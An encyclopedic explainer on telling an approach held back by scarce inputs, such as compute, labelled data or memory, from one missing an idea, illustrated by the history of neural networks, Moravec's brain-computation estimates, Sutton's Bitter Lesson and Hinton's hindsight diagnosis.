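# Dependence on exponentially improving inputs as a sign of a neglected approach's promise

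## What it means for an approach to be waiting on better inputs

Some research approaches give poor results for years because an input they depend on is scarce, then give good results once it becomes plentiful. Artificial neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, are the best-known case. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the late 1980s, but the computers and data needed to make them work on hard problems arrived more than twenty years later. Someone deciding whether to fund, join or abandon a weak-looking line of work therefore can't easily tell from its present results whether it is a dead end or a sound approach that is too early.

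An *input* is something an approach uses but does not itself supply. The usual example is *compute*, the number of operations available for calculation, but data and expert labour are inputs too. Provable safety, the test case of the later sections, is a research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Its scarce input is the expert labour of writing mathematical proofs. The physicist John Hopfield ran short of compute in 1982. According to Anna Davour's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), he built a network of 30 nodes and then tried one of 100, which was too complicated for the computer he was using. If every node connects to every other, a network of 30 nodes has 435 connections and one of 100 has 4,950. Language models can now have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

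### Exponential improvement

An input improves exponentially when the amount a fixed sum of money buys grows by the same factor over every equal period. Its *doubling time* is how long that amount takes to double. After n doublings, the same money buys 2 to the power of n times as much, so ten doublings give a factor of 1,024 and twenty give a factor of about a million.

Computing has gone through more than twenty doublings. Hans Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, charted the computing speed that $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards and found a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, between 1940 and 1980. That is one doubling every two years, matching the rate Moravec gives for the 1950s to the 1970s in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. The doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about a year by the late 1990s, a rate at which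 a millionfold gain takes twenty years.

Growth of this kind is easy to overlook because little of it happens within a single project. If the available compute doubles every two years, it nearly triples during a three-year project and grows about a thousandfold over twenty years.

### Neural networks and what they consume

A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from units in the layer below, multiplies each by the strength (or "weight") of the connection between the two units, adds up the products and passes a result to the layer above. Layers between the first and the last are called "hidden" layers. *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises hot dogs. Its input is a 100-by-100-pixel picture, represented as 10,000 numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and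 its top layer has two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". Everything the network can do depends on its weights, which start out random and change during training, so no programmer has to write down what a hot dog looks like.

Training of this sort needs *labelled data*, meaning examples with the correct answer attached, such as pictures that a person has marked as showing a hot dog or not. Labelling takes people's time. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures, each labelled with one of nearly 22,000 categories. Li and a student first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates and calculated that the work would take more than 18 years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Paying people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks cut the time to two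 years. Labelled data thus became quicker to produce for a reason unrelated to faster chips.

*Backpropagation* is the procedure that computes how each connection should change to reduce the network's error. It runs as follows:

- The network processes a labelled example, and the program measures how far the output is from the label.
- For each connection into the last layer, the program computes whether a slightly larger weight would raise or lower the error, and how steeply.
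- It then moves down a layer. The effect of a hidden unit on the error is the sum of the effects of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection between them and by how strongly the upper unit reacts to a change in what it receives. This gives the figures for the next set of connections, and so on to the bottom.
- Every weight shifts a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the program goes on to more examples.

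LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, describe backpropagation as a practical application of the chain rule from calculus. Its main advantage is efficiency, since a single backward pass computes how to adjust every weight in the network.

A *GPU*, or graphics processor, is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, while a computer's ordinary processor mostly works through its instructions in sequence. Chip makers developed GPUs for video games, where different parts of the chip draw different parts of the screen. Training a neural network divides up just as well, because it repeats the same small multiplications and additions over millions of connections. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton report that in speech recognition around 2009, GPUs let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster. Neural-network researchers had done nothing to bring about these chips, which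 were paid for by people who wanted better games.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made backpropagation widely known, although others had found it earlier. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had abandoned both backpropagation and neural networks. In 2012 a network trained by backpropagation on GPUs won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and computer-vision researchers then rapidly gave up their hand-engineered methods, as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe in *Deep Learning for AI*. Most of this account comes from the people whose approach won, and some of it is disputed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another neural-network pioneer, objects in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that networks running on GPUs had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, so the years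 of neglect ended earlier than is usually claimed.

### Binding inputs and missing ideas

An approach may use several inputs, and adding more of one may not improve it. The *binding input* is the one whose shortage currently limits the approach, so more of it would raise performance at once. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who won the 2012 ImageNet competition, thought their approach was limited in this way. They wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted 2017) that all their experiments suggested their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". In a prologue to the reprint, they say deep networks disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and far more computation than were available then.

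Neural networks were short of two inputs at once, computing power and labelled data. Understanding AI compares the 2012 network with one that Yann LeCun described in 1998. The designs differed little, but the earlier network had 60,000 adjustable weights and the later one had 60 million. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained the larger network. Even with a big enough supercomputer, LeCun would have lacked the labelled pictures to train it. A forecast of computing power alone would have missed the shortage of labelled data, which would have limited progress once compute was plentiful.

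A *missing idea* is a method or concept that nobody has found yet and that an approach needs no matter how much of the input it has. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, raised this possibility in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). Moravec, then McCarthy's student, held that computing power determined how fast AI progressed. McCarthy replied that there was no guarantee that the field's current ideas could produce human-level intelligence "with even a billion times the present processing power". He also thought that existing computers could do it if programmed well enough, but he granted that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. An approach that lacks an idea can therefore still benefit from more of an input.

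Neural networks first needed a new idea, and then needed better inputs. In the 1970s, researchers knew that networks with hidden layers could in theory solve many kinds of problems, but according to MIT Technology Review, nobody knew how to train them. That is nearly true, though LeCun, Bengio and Hinton say that several groups independently discovered a training method during the 1970s and 1980s, and that the method was not widely understood until the mid-1980s.

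The line between an input and an idea is also less sharp than the two definitions suggest. With enough compute, for example, a crude method could replace backpropagation: change one weight slightly, run the network again to see whether the error fell, and repeat for every other weight. For a network with 60 million weights, this takes about 60 million runs per training example, while backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass. Making up the difference would take about 25 extra doublings of compute, or fifty years at a doubling time of two years. "No amount of the input" therefore usually has to mean no amount that anyone can expect to get.

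### The argument and its five conditions

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues for betting on an improving input, computation. Most AI research, he says, has proceeded as if the available computation were constant. On that assumption, the main way to improve a system is to build human knowledge into it, which does help for a while. But as the price of computation falls exponentially, systems built on human knowledge plateau, and methods based on search or learning overtake them because they can use almost any amount of computation. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

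Someone who takes this to heart may start to count an approach's hunger for compute as a point in its favour. That is too quick, since plenty of bad ideas are also hungry for compute. Written out in full, the inference needs five premises:

1. Response: more of the input improves the approach's results.
2. Shortage: the input is what the approach lacks, and no idea is missing.
3. Supply: the input will keep improving, by a large factor, within the time that matters.
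4. Advantage: the approach gains more from the improvement than its rivals do.
5. Aim: what improves is what people want from the approach.

If all five hold, the approach will probably overtake its rivals at something worth doing, and its weakness today is a poor reason to drop it. The list is this reference's own arrangement of arguments that Sutton, McCarthy and others made separately. Sutton's essay is mainly about Response, Supply and Advantage, and touches on Shortage only in the remark that computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

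All five premises must hold. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how the available hardware and software decide which research ideas win, applies to computing the Anna Karenina principle, under which the lack of any one of several factors is enough to doom an undertaking. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only about 33 per cent. That figure is a rough guide, because the premises are not quite independent in practice. If one premise fails, dependence on the input is no longer a reason for hope, though the approach is not necessarily worthless, since somebody may still find the missing idea.

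The simplest neural networks show how an approach can fail to respond to better inputs. Suppose a single unit receives two signals, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and switches on when ax + by is greater than a threshold t. It should switch on for one signal or the other but not for both. It must stay off when both signals are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either signal alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly switches on for both. More data or compute cannot fix this. *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (Nobel Committee for Physics, 2024) uses the same problem to explain why the early networks, which had no trainable hidden layer, were limited, and why the 1986 demonstration that backpropagation could train such a layer mattered so much.

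Shortage's example is the neural network with hidden layers in the early 1970s. A computer a thousand times faster would not have helped most researchers, because they had no practical way to train such a network.

Charles Babbage's analytical engine shows what happens without Supply. Babbage designed it in 1837 to carry out, in theory, any computation, but he had difficulty making parts precise enough, and nobody ever built it. Suitable technology arrived only around the Second World War. By then, Hooker writes, no continuous path led from Babbage's work to modern computing, and others had to rediscover ideas such as the stored program. Even when an input steadily gets cheaper, the people who need it may not benefit. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about one million instructions per second for some 35 years,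 until around 1990, even though the machines became far cheaper over that time.

Computer chess is an example of a failure of Advantage. Programs built on human knowledge of the game could also run on each new generation of computers, but programs built on massive search gained much more from them, and one beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A forecaster who predicted in 1980 that cheaper computing would improve the knowledge-based programs could have been right about that and still have chosen the less successful approach.

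The same match also illustrates Aim. Researchers on the losing side complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. Sutton calls them bad losers, which is fair if the goal was to win at chess. But some researchers had taken up the game to learn how people think, and they can learn very little about that from a search program that beats Kasparov, however cheap computing becomes.

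## Estimating how much computing a task needs: Moravec's method

A forecast of when an input will become plentiful is of little use without an estimate of how much of it the approach needs. A vision program that runs too slowly may need ten times as much computing power or a million times as much, and if computing power doubles every two years, the larger increase will take more than thirty years longer. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, spent about three decades estimating how much more computing power human-level AI would need. He started long before anyone could check his estimates.

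Moravec had met the shortage as a doctoral student working on the Stanford Cart, a camera on a platform with bicycle wheels. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a recent interview with him, the Cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed its pictures, then rolled forward a metre and stopped again.

When a program already does a job correctly but too slowly, its running time is enough to measure how much more computing power it needs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, cites programs that took about an hour to find three-dimensional objects in clutter at 10 *MIPS* (million instructions per second). At 10,000 MIPS, the speed he gives for the task, the same work takes under four seconds.

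This only works if somebody has written the program, and nobody had written one that could do everything a human brain does, even slowly. So Moravec picked a part of the brain whose job computers could already do, counted the instructions they used, and scaled up to the whole brain.

### The gap in 1976

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared human vision with the PDP-10, a mainframe then common in AI laboratories. He assumed that the visual system handles ten images per second, each with a million points, and applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each image. That makes 10,000 full-image operations per second. A tightly hand-coded program on the PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point image is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds, so the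 machine was too slow by a factor of 10,000 times 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

The figure of a thousand operations is the weakest part of the estimate. Moravec got it by comparing the thickness of the visual cortex with the depth of the neurons that carry out one simple operation. This assumes that the cortex computes as intensively as the better-understood tissue near the retina.

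Moravec also estimated the whole brain's computing power by counting how often its neurons can change state, ignoring what they are doing. Forty billion neurons, each switching on or off up to a thousand times a second, can produce 40 trillion bits of change per second, about a million times a PDP-10's maximum.

Moravec thought a gap of this size was distorting the whole field. He wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but computers weren't powerful enough to run them, so researchers spent their time looking for more efficient methods that might not exist. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, comparing their work to designing an aeroplane without a decent engine.

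### The retina calculation

By 1998 Moravec had a cleaner calculation that started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina's function is simple compared with the rest of the brain's and resembles what robot-vision programs do.

1. The nerve leaving the retina has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. One image therefore needs a million detections.
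2. A robot-vision program uses about 100 instructions per detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it takes 1,000 million instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

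The first three steps rest on anatomy and on the length of working programs. Most of the uncertainty is in the fourth step. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The brain has 30,000 times the volume of a retina exactly that size, so even his factor of 100,000 is only approximate. Scaling by the number of neurons changes the answer much more. The paper gives the brain 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower the total to 1 million MIPS.

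Several researchers challenged Moravec's calculation in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), which includes his replies. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina could stand for the brain, because the retina is flat, highly optimised and rather uniform, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. He also preferred to scale by neurons and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But scaling by neurons gives a smaller ratio of brain to retina, and therefore a lower estimate for the brain.

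Sandberg made a stronger point with a separate estimate that did not use the retina. He grouped the cortex's neurons into about 100 million columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to about 1 per cent of the others, there are 100 trillion links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

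Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He defended using volume because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, so computation should scale with the amount of tissue. He accepted that his estimate could be too high, if the retina is more efficient than average tissue, or too low, if it is less efficient. But he rejected counting signals because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," and a structure can switch a great deal while computing little.

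That last reply is good, but it only holds where somebody knows what the final computation is. People had a fair idea of this for the retina but not for most of the cortex, where choosing between Moravec's figure and Sandberg's was largely a matter of taste.

A hundredfold disagreement between two estimates amounts to fewer than seven doublings of computing power. If computing doubles every year, the estimates put the arrival of the hardware about seven years apart, and if it doubles every two years, about thirteen. That gap is too wide for planning a three-year project, but small enough to distinguish "within a working lifetime" from "in several centuries". By Moravec's account, many long-serving AI researchers expected it to take centuries.

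### The Deep Blue check

Moravec offered computer chess as independent support for his retina calculation. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue, for chess alone, at about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, the near-equal match was about what the retina calculation predicted.

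Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, however, and the fraction came from the estimate it was meant to confirm. Sandberg's figure would make the efficiency one part in 3,000, which is no less believable for an organ that did not evolve to play chess. Even a brain equivalent to less than 3 million MIPS would be compatible with the match, because a person who considers far fewer positions than Deep Blue may need less computation to play as well. The match therefore adds very little support for the estimate, since nearly any other estimate would also fit it.

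### How the estimate and the date moved

In 2004 Moravec set down how his expectations had changed over thirty years:

| Period | Operations per second to match the brain | How he got the figure | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | Counting switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
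| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | Retina, scaled up by volume | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec's predicted date slipped by more than forty years, more because his assumed budget fell than because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose. The brain estimate rose a hundredfold, which takes fewer than seven doublings of computing power per dollar to make up. Over the same period, the budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of over a million, which takes more than twenty doublings. In the 1970s he had pictured an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. When it became clear that nobody would pay for one, he began to ask when the hardware would be cheap enough for people to buy for ordinary reasons. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of humans were available.

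He also got the price of computing wrong in 1976. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and he expected a thousandfold improvement within ten years. On that basis, $1 million would buy human equivalence by about 1986. By his later figures, the price of 1 MIPS did not fall to $1,000 until 1990. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations per second for about $6 million, which Moravec called a record low cost. That is about 1.7 trillion operations per second per million dollars, so the price he had expected in 1986 arrived in the early 2000s.

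The doubling time matters at least as much as the brain estimate. Moravec put the power available to an individual AI program in 1998 at about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would last until 2016 at one doubling a year and until 2033 at one every two years. His forecast, "before 2030", lies between those dates.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec thought AI lacked computing power, so he had to explain why decades of faster computers had helped it so little. He argued that AI programs had been stuck at around 1 MIPS while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990.

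The computing power available to each AI program stayed roughly flat until 1990 because researchers had less and less money to spend on each machine. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives the price of the machines they used in each period. In the mid-1960s, when American defence funding was lavish, they had $10 million computers. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each drop in price cancelled the gain in computing power per dollar. There were also many more researchers to equip. By 1990, a $1,000 personal computer provided 1 MIPS and budgets did not need to fall further, so the power available to each program began to double every year.

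If this is right, and everyone ran the field's methods on machines of about 1 MIPS, then thirty years of poor results show only how those methods perform at that power. They are not strong evidence against the methods themselves. Anyone assessing a neglected approach should therefore ask how much of the relevant input, in this case computing power, its researchers had.

Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the 1998 exchange, asked whether the claim was about the typical researcher's computer or the best one any researcher had. If progress depended on the typical computer, a field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest, a proposal he and Moravec went on to debate. If it depended on the best computer, Moravec needed to show that no researcher had a better one than he claimed. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection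 Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

Moravec replied that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but delays in passing data between them limited him to about 40 MIPS of useful work. His desktop workstation gave him 20 MIPS. He said other laboratories had the same trouble and hardly used their Connection Machines. The nominal size of an input can therefore greatly overstate how much of it an approach can use.

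Events after 1990 fit Moravec's account. Programs began to read printed text and recognise continuous speech, and robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, drove across the country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Computer chess also supports his account, because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines throughout the long stall, and chess programs kept improving.

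Some of this progress also depended on data. One of Moravec's examples is Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry, and it had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. It needed those recordings to learn from and a computer faster than 1 MIPS to run on.

### Hanson's objection: fields limited by knowledge

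Hanson also objected that Moravec's evidence came from an unrepresentative set of fields, namely chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processor speed limited progress in them. Those researchers chose problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, and they attributed slow progress there to the amount of knowledge somebody had to encode. Moravec's examples therefore showed progress tracking computing power only in fields where people had already expected it to matter, which gave no reason to expect the same elsewhere.

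Moravec answered that those researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to build intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human competence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson noticed that this was a concession, because if a machine needs all that knowledge too, faster hardware might not help it acquire the knowledge any faster. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he held that under the conditions of the time, computing power determined the rate of progress.

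Moravec and Hanson both turned out to be partly right. Language models did need a vast store of knowledge, as Hanson's knowledge-limited researchers had said. They got it by training on internet text that people had written for other purposes, and learning from so much text took enormous computing power. Robotics, in contrast, lacked data, Fortune (2026) reported in January, because nothing comparable to the internet exists for robots' physical interactions. Moravec had expected robots to lead the way to general intelligence, but by then the shortage holding them back was closer to the one Hanson had described.

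Włodzisław Duch, another participant in the exchange, objected that speed was only one necessary condition and that a machine also needed the right structure. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, whereas the computers of early AI had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of about a hundred million. The comparison is a good reason not to blame the ideas for failures on machines with so little computing power, but it doesn't show that the ideas were sufficient. Moravec's 1976 essay puts elephant brains at about six times human size, yet elephants don't have human intelligence.

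### The forecast against the record

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of questions written for an interview with him, gives his 1988 prediction as about 10 trillion operations per second for $1,000 by the 2030s and calls it "remarkably accurate". (Moravec's own recollection in 2004 was $10,000, an easier target.) Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, has a rated peak of about 83 trillion arithmetic operations per second, or about 52 trillion per $1,000. This is well above the 1988 figure and about half the 100 trillion that Moravec forecast in 1998. But $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,200 in 2026, so the card roughly meets the later forecast after adjusting for inflation.

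It does so only if a graphics chip's peak arithmetic speed counts. Moravec calculated MIPS from benchmarks that mixed many kinds of work, and a graphics chip approaches its peak only on highly parallel work. A desktop computer's main processor still falls far short of 100 million MIPS.

Whether 100 trillion operations per second was the right target is much less clear. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the computation needed to match the brain, one of which scales up from a part such as the retina, as Moravec did. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion operations per second would be enough, which is ten times Moravec's last figure and a tenth of Sandberg's. But his range for the ordinary electrical signalling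 between neurons ran from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion, so twenty-two more years of neuroscience had not reduced the uncertainty much. The success of AI cannot settle the question either, because a program may reach the same ability with much more or much less computation than a brain.

Moravec's figure also covers only running a mind, and a system has to learn before it can run. A brain that performs 100 trillion operations a second has performed about 100 billion trillion by the age of thirty. A computer of equal speed would need thirty years to repeat them, and a thousand such computers would need less than two weeks. In 1998 Moravec suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own processors and then copy the results into each robot. But his predicted date did not account for the computing that this training would require,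 and he was wrong to think that nobody would spend heavily on building artificial minds before the hardware was cheap. Spending on AI chips is now many billions of dollars, which is closer to the Apollo-style project he had given up on in the 1970s.

Moravec's dates for human-level ability are harder to judge, partly because people disagree about what he predicted. The wiki entry *Hans Moravec* cites a criticism from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says Moravec was nearly right about processing power but wrong to forecast human-level AI by 2010. A supercomputer had reached Moravec's 1980s estimate for the brain by 2004, and no human-level AI followed by 2010. But the forecasts in his 2004 retrospective are mostly about when people could buy the hardware, rather than when machines would reach human-level ability. Elon University's archive of predictions includes a bolder forecast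 from 1995, that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots", and that date is still some way off.

Moravec's broader thesis is that the performance of AI follows the hardware its researchers can get. It has persuaded people who once worked on specialised designs instead. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) recalls spending months at Oxford designing specialised structures for computer vision. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computing power beat them. Albanie now calls Moravec's sentence stating the thesis among the most consequential in the literature.

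Accepting the thesis would not have told anyone which approach to back. Moravec expected learning to displace hand-coding as computers became more powerful, and he had watched this happen in text recognition. Programs at 10 MIPS used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while programs above 100 MIPS learned from examples. But he did not think neural networks would do the learning. In his reply to Sandberg, he wrote that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed "much superior for robots". He reasoned that the brain has to work with masses of very slow components, whereas robots had fast processors that carry out instructions in sequence. Much of the later growth in affordable computing came instead from GPUs, which favoured neural networks.

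In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon. According to Huxiu, Moravec did not take them seriously because he thought they copied a structure that nobody understood. Huxiu also reports that he expected advanced AI to consist of purpose-built modules. Someone who accepted every number in his 1998 paper could reasonably have invested in those modules instead of neural networks.

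## Telling a shortage of inputs from a missing idea: the case of neural networks

When Moravec estimated how much computing a task needs, he assumed that somebody knew how to do the task and needed only a fast enough machine. If nobody knows how, a fast enough machine will be of little use. The two situations look much alike from inside a laboratory, because in both the program gives poor results and the people who believe in it think it would do better with more of some input. A few tests help to tell a shortage of inputs from a missing idea, and neural networks are a good case to try them on because the outcome is now well known.

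### Running the method slowly

The simplest test is whether the method already works when run slowly, since a method that lacks only speed should work for anyone willing to wait. The test comes from John McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, in which McCarthy called Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and explained how Moravec could prove him wrong. On Moravec's own figures, one picture should take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or a little under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On a faster machine, the KL-10, it should take only about nine hours. So if Moravec had a solution, he should have been able to demonstrate it.

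He had no such program. He had estimated how many operations vision takes, but he had not worked out which operations they were or what a program should do with their results, and a faster computer would not have solved either problem. A narrower task could pass the test. The Stanford Cart could move, but it paused for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. On a computer a hundred times faster, each pause would have lasted less than ten seconds.

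Passing the test is good evidence that an approach lacks compute rather than an idea. Failing it is much weaker evidence of a missing idea, because waiting can't fix every kind of shortage.

Waiting longer can't make up for a lack of memory. On the podcast *Machine Learning*, Geoffrey Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell about the machine he used as a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Forty people shared its 192 kilobytes of memory, and its disk, which was considered huge at the time, held two megabytes. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a network with about 12 million weights. At four bytes per weight, it takes up about 48 megabytes, 24 times the capacity of that disk.

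Running a program for longer doesn't produce more labelled data either. Hinton's showpiece for backpropagation in 1986 was a small network that learned facts about family trees, such as who was whose father. He had 112 facts and used 104 for training and eight for testing. No amount of further training on those facts would have taught the network about any other family.

The third difficulty is that one run is seldom enough. Cireşan and colleagues trained five networks on a GPU, and training the best one took 114.5 hours. The GPU ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed roughly six months for the same run. They also estimate that processors had been at least 20 times slower a little over a decade earlier. On a processor from that time, the run would have taken more than ten years, and training all five networks would have taken more than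 thirty. Nobody in the late 1990s could have run McCarthy's test on these networks within a normal career, even though the main thing missing was speed.

People can also give up too early on experiments they have enough computing power to run. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, found it didn't work very well and dropped it. Hinton went back to it in 1985 and found it worked pretty well.

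### Hinton's changing diagnosis

By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had concluded that an idea was missing. The popular explanation was that backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers. In his Turing Award lecture, Hinton recalls that some people thought training got stuck in "local optima", settings of the weights that every small change makes worse even though much better settings exist. Others thought it crazy to expect a big network that started from random weights to learn a hard task, unless people first built in some knowledge of the task. Hinton says most of these explanations were wrong.

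He gave his own diagnosis in a 2012 lecture. He said that computers had been thousands of times too slow, that labelled data sets had been hundreds of times too small, and that researchers had started their networks with badly chosen weights, usually too small. He later raised the figures to millions for computers and thousands for data, in a list that Gao repeats for students in *A brief history of deep learning*. The list also includes the badly chosen starting weights and a fourth problem, the wrong type of *non-linearity*, which is the rule by which a unit turns the sum of its incoming signals into an output.

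The jump from thousands to millions may reflect the harder tasks that networks took on rather than a correction, since a computer is too slow only relative to a particular task. The computers of the mid-1990s were fast enough to read the digits on cheques, and according to Understanding AI, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 per cent of all the cheques deposited in the United States. The same computers were much too slow for large photographs, and they fell even further short for translating between languages.

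The starting weights and the non-linearity, by contrast, are ideas. Along any one path down through the network, each layer multiplies backpropagation's error signal by a weight and by the slope of the non-linearity. A common choice of non-linearity was an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, whose slope is never more than one quarter. If the weights are about 1, the signal shrinks at least fourfold at each layer, and after five layers at most 1/1,024 of it is left. The lowest layers then hardly learn anything, and smaller starting weights make the problem worse. A *rectified linear unit* outputs its sum unchanged if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is exactly 1 when the sum is positive, so it doesn't shrink the signal. It takes no extra compute, and somebody could have used it in 1986.

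A technique counts as a missing idea if a network could not have managed without it, however much compute it had. Hinton tends to treat improvements in technique as secondary. He told Mitchell that there were "other little problems", including the need for better kinds of units and better ways to stop a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

He did not think so at the time. In another interview, Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, he says his student Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, kept telling him that bigger networks would work better. Hinton thought this was "a bit of a copout" and that they would need new ideas too. He now says Sutskever was basically right. He and his colleagues had expected computers to become perhaps 100 times faster, which is fewer than seven doublings, but he puts the actual gain at something like a billion times, or about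 thirty doublings. They spent their effort on clever ideas for problems that, in his view, more data and computation would have solved. When Mitchell mentioned the long wait for both, Hinton added that they had waited "not realizing that that was the main problem."

This makes his account more believable, since he was not simply making excuses for bad results in the 1990s, but it is still a judgement made in hindsight by one of the winners. It also means that asking an approach's most committed supporters what it lacks may not help much, since Hinton had good reason to blame the hardware and mostly didn't. In the mid-1980s he even withdrew as an author of the books that made backpropagation famous, because he thought it was a silly idea compared with another kind of network he was working on.

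### A bet from 1995

A written bet from 1995 is better evidence of what experts expected than anyone's memories. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, made the bet with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of *support vector machines*, and Hinton showed it to his students in the 2012 lecture. Roughly speaking, a support vector machine compares a new example with examples from its training data and learns only how much each comparison should count, so it has a single layer of learned weights. Support vector machines were easier to use than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton grants that in the 1990s other methods worked better than neural networks on data sets of modest size.

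Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical understanding of why big neural networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but he would also win if he found the explanation himself. He bet too that by 2005 nobody would still be using such networks. Hinton judged that both men were wrong. The explanation had not arrived by 2000, and people went on using the networks. Vapnik was close to right about the networks' popularity, though. Cireşan and colleagues describe a general trend towards more complex support vector machines in digit recognition, even though a neural network had set the record in 2003.

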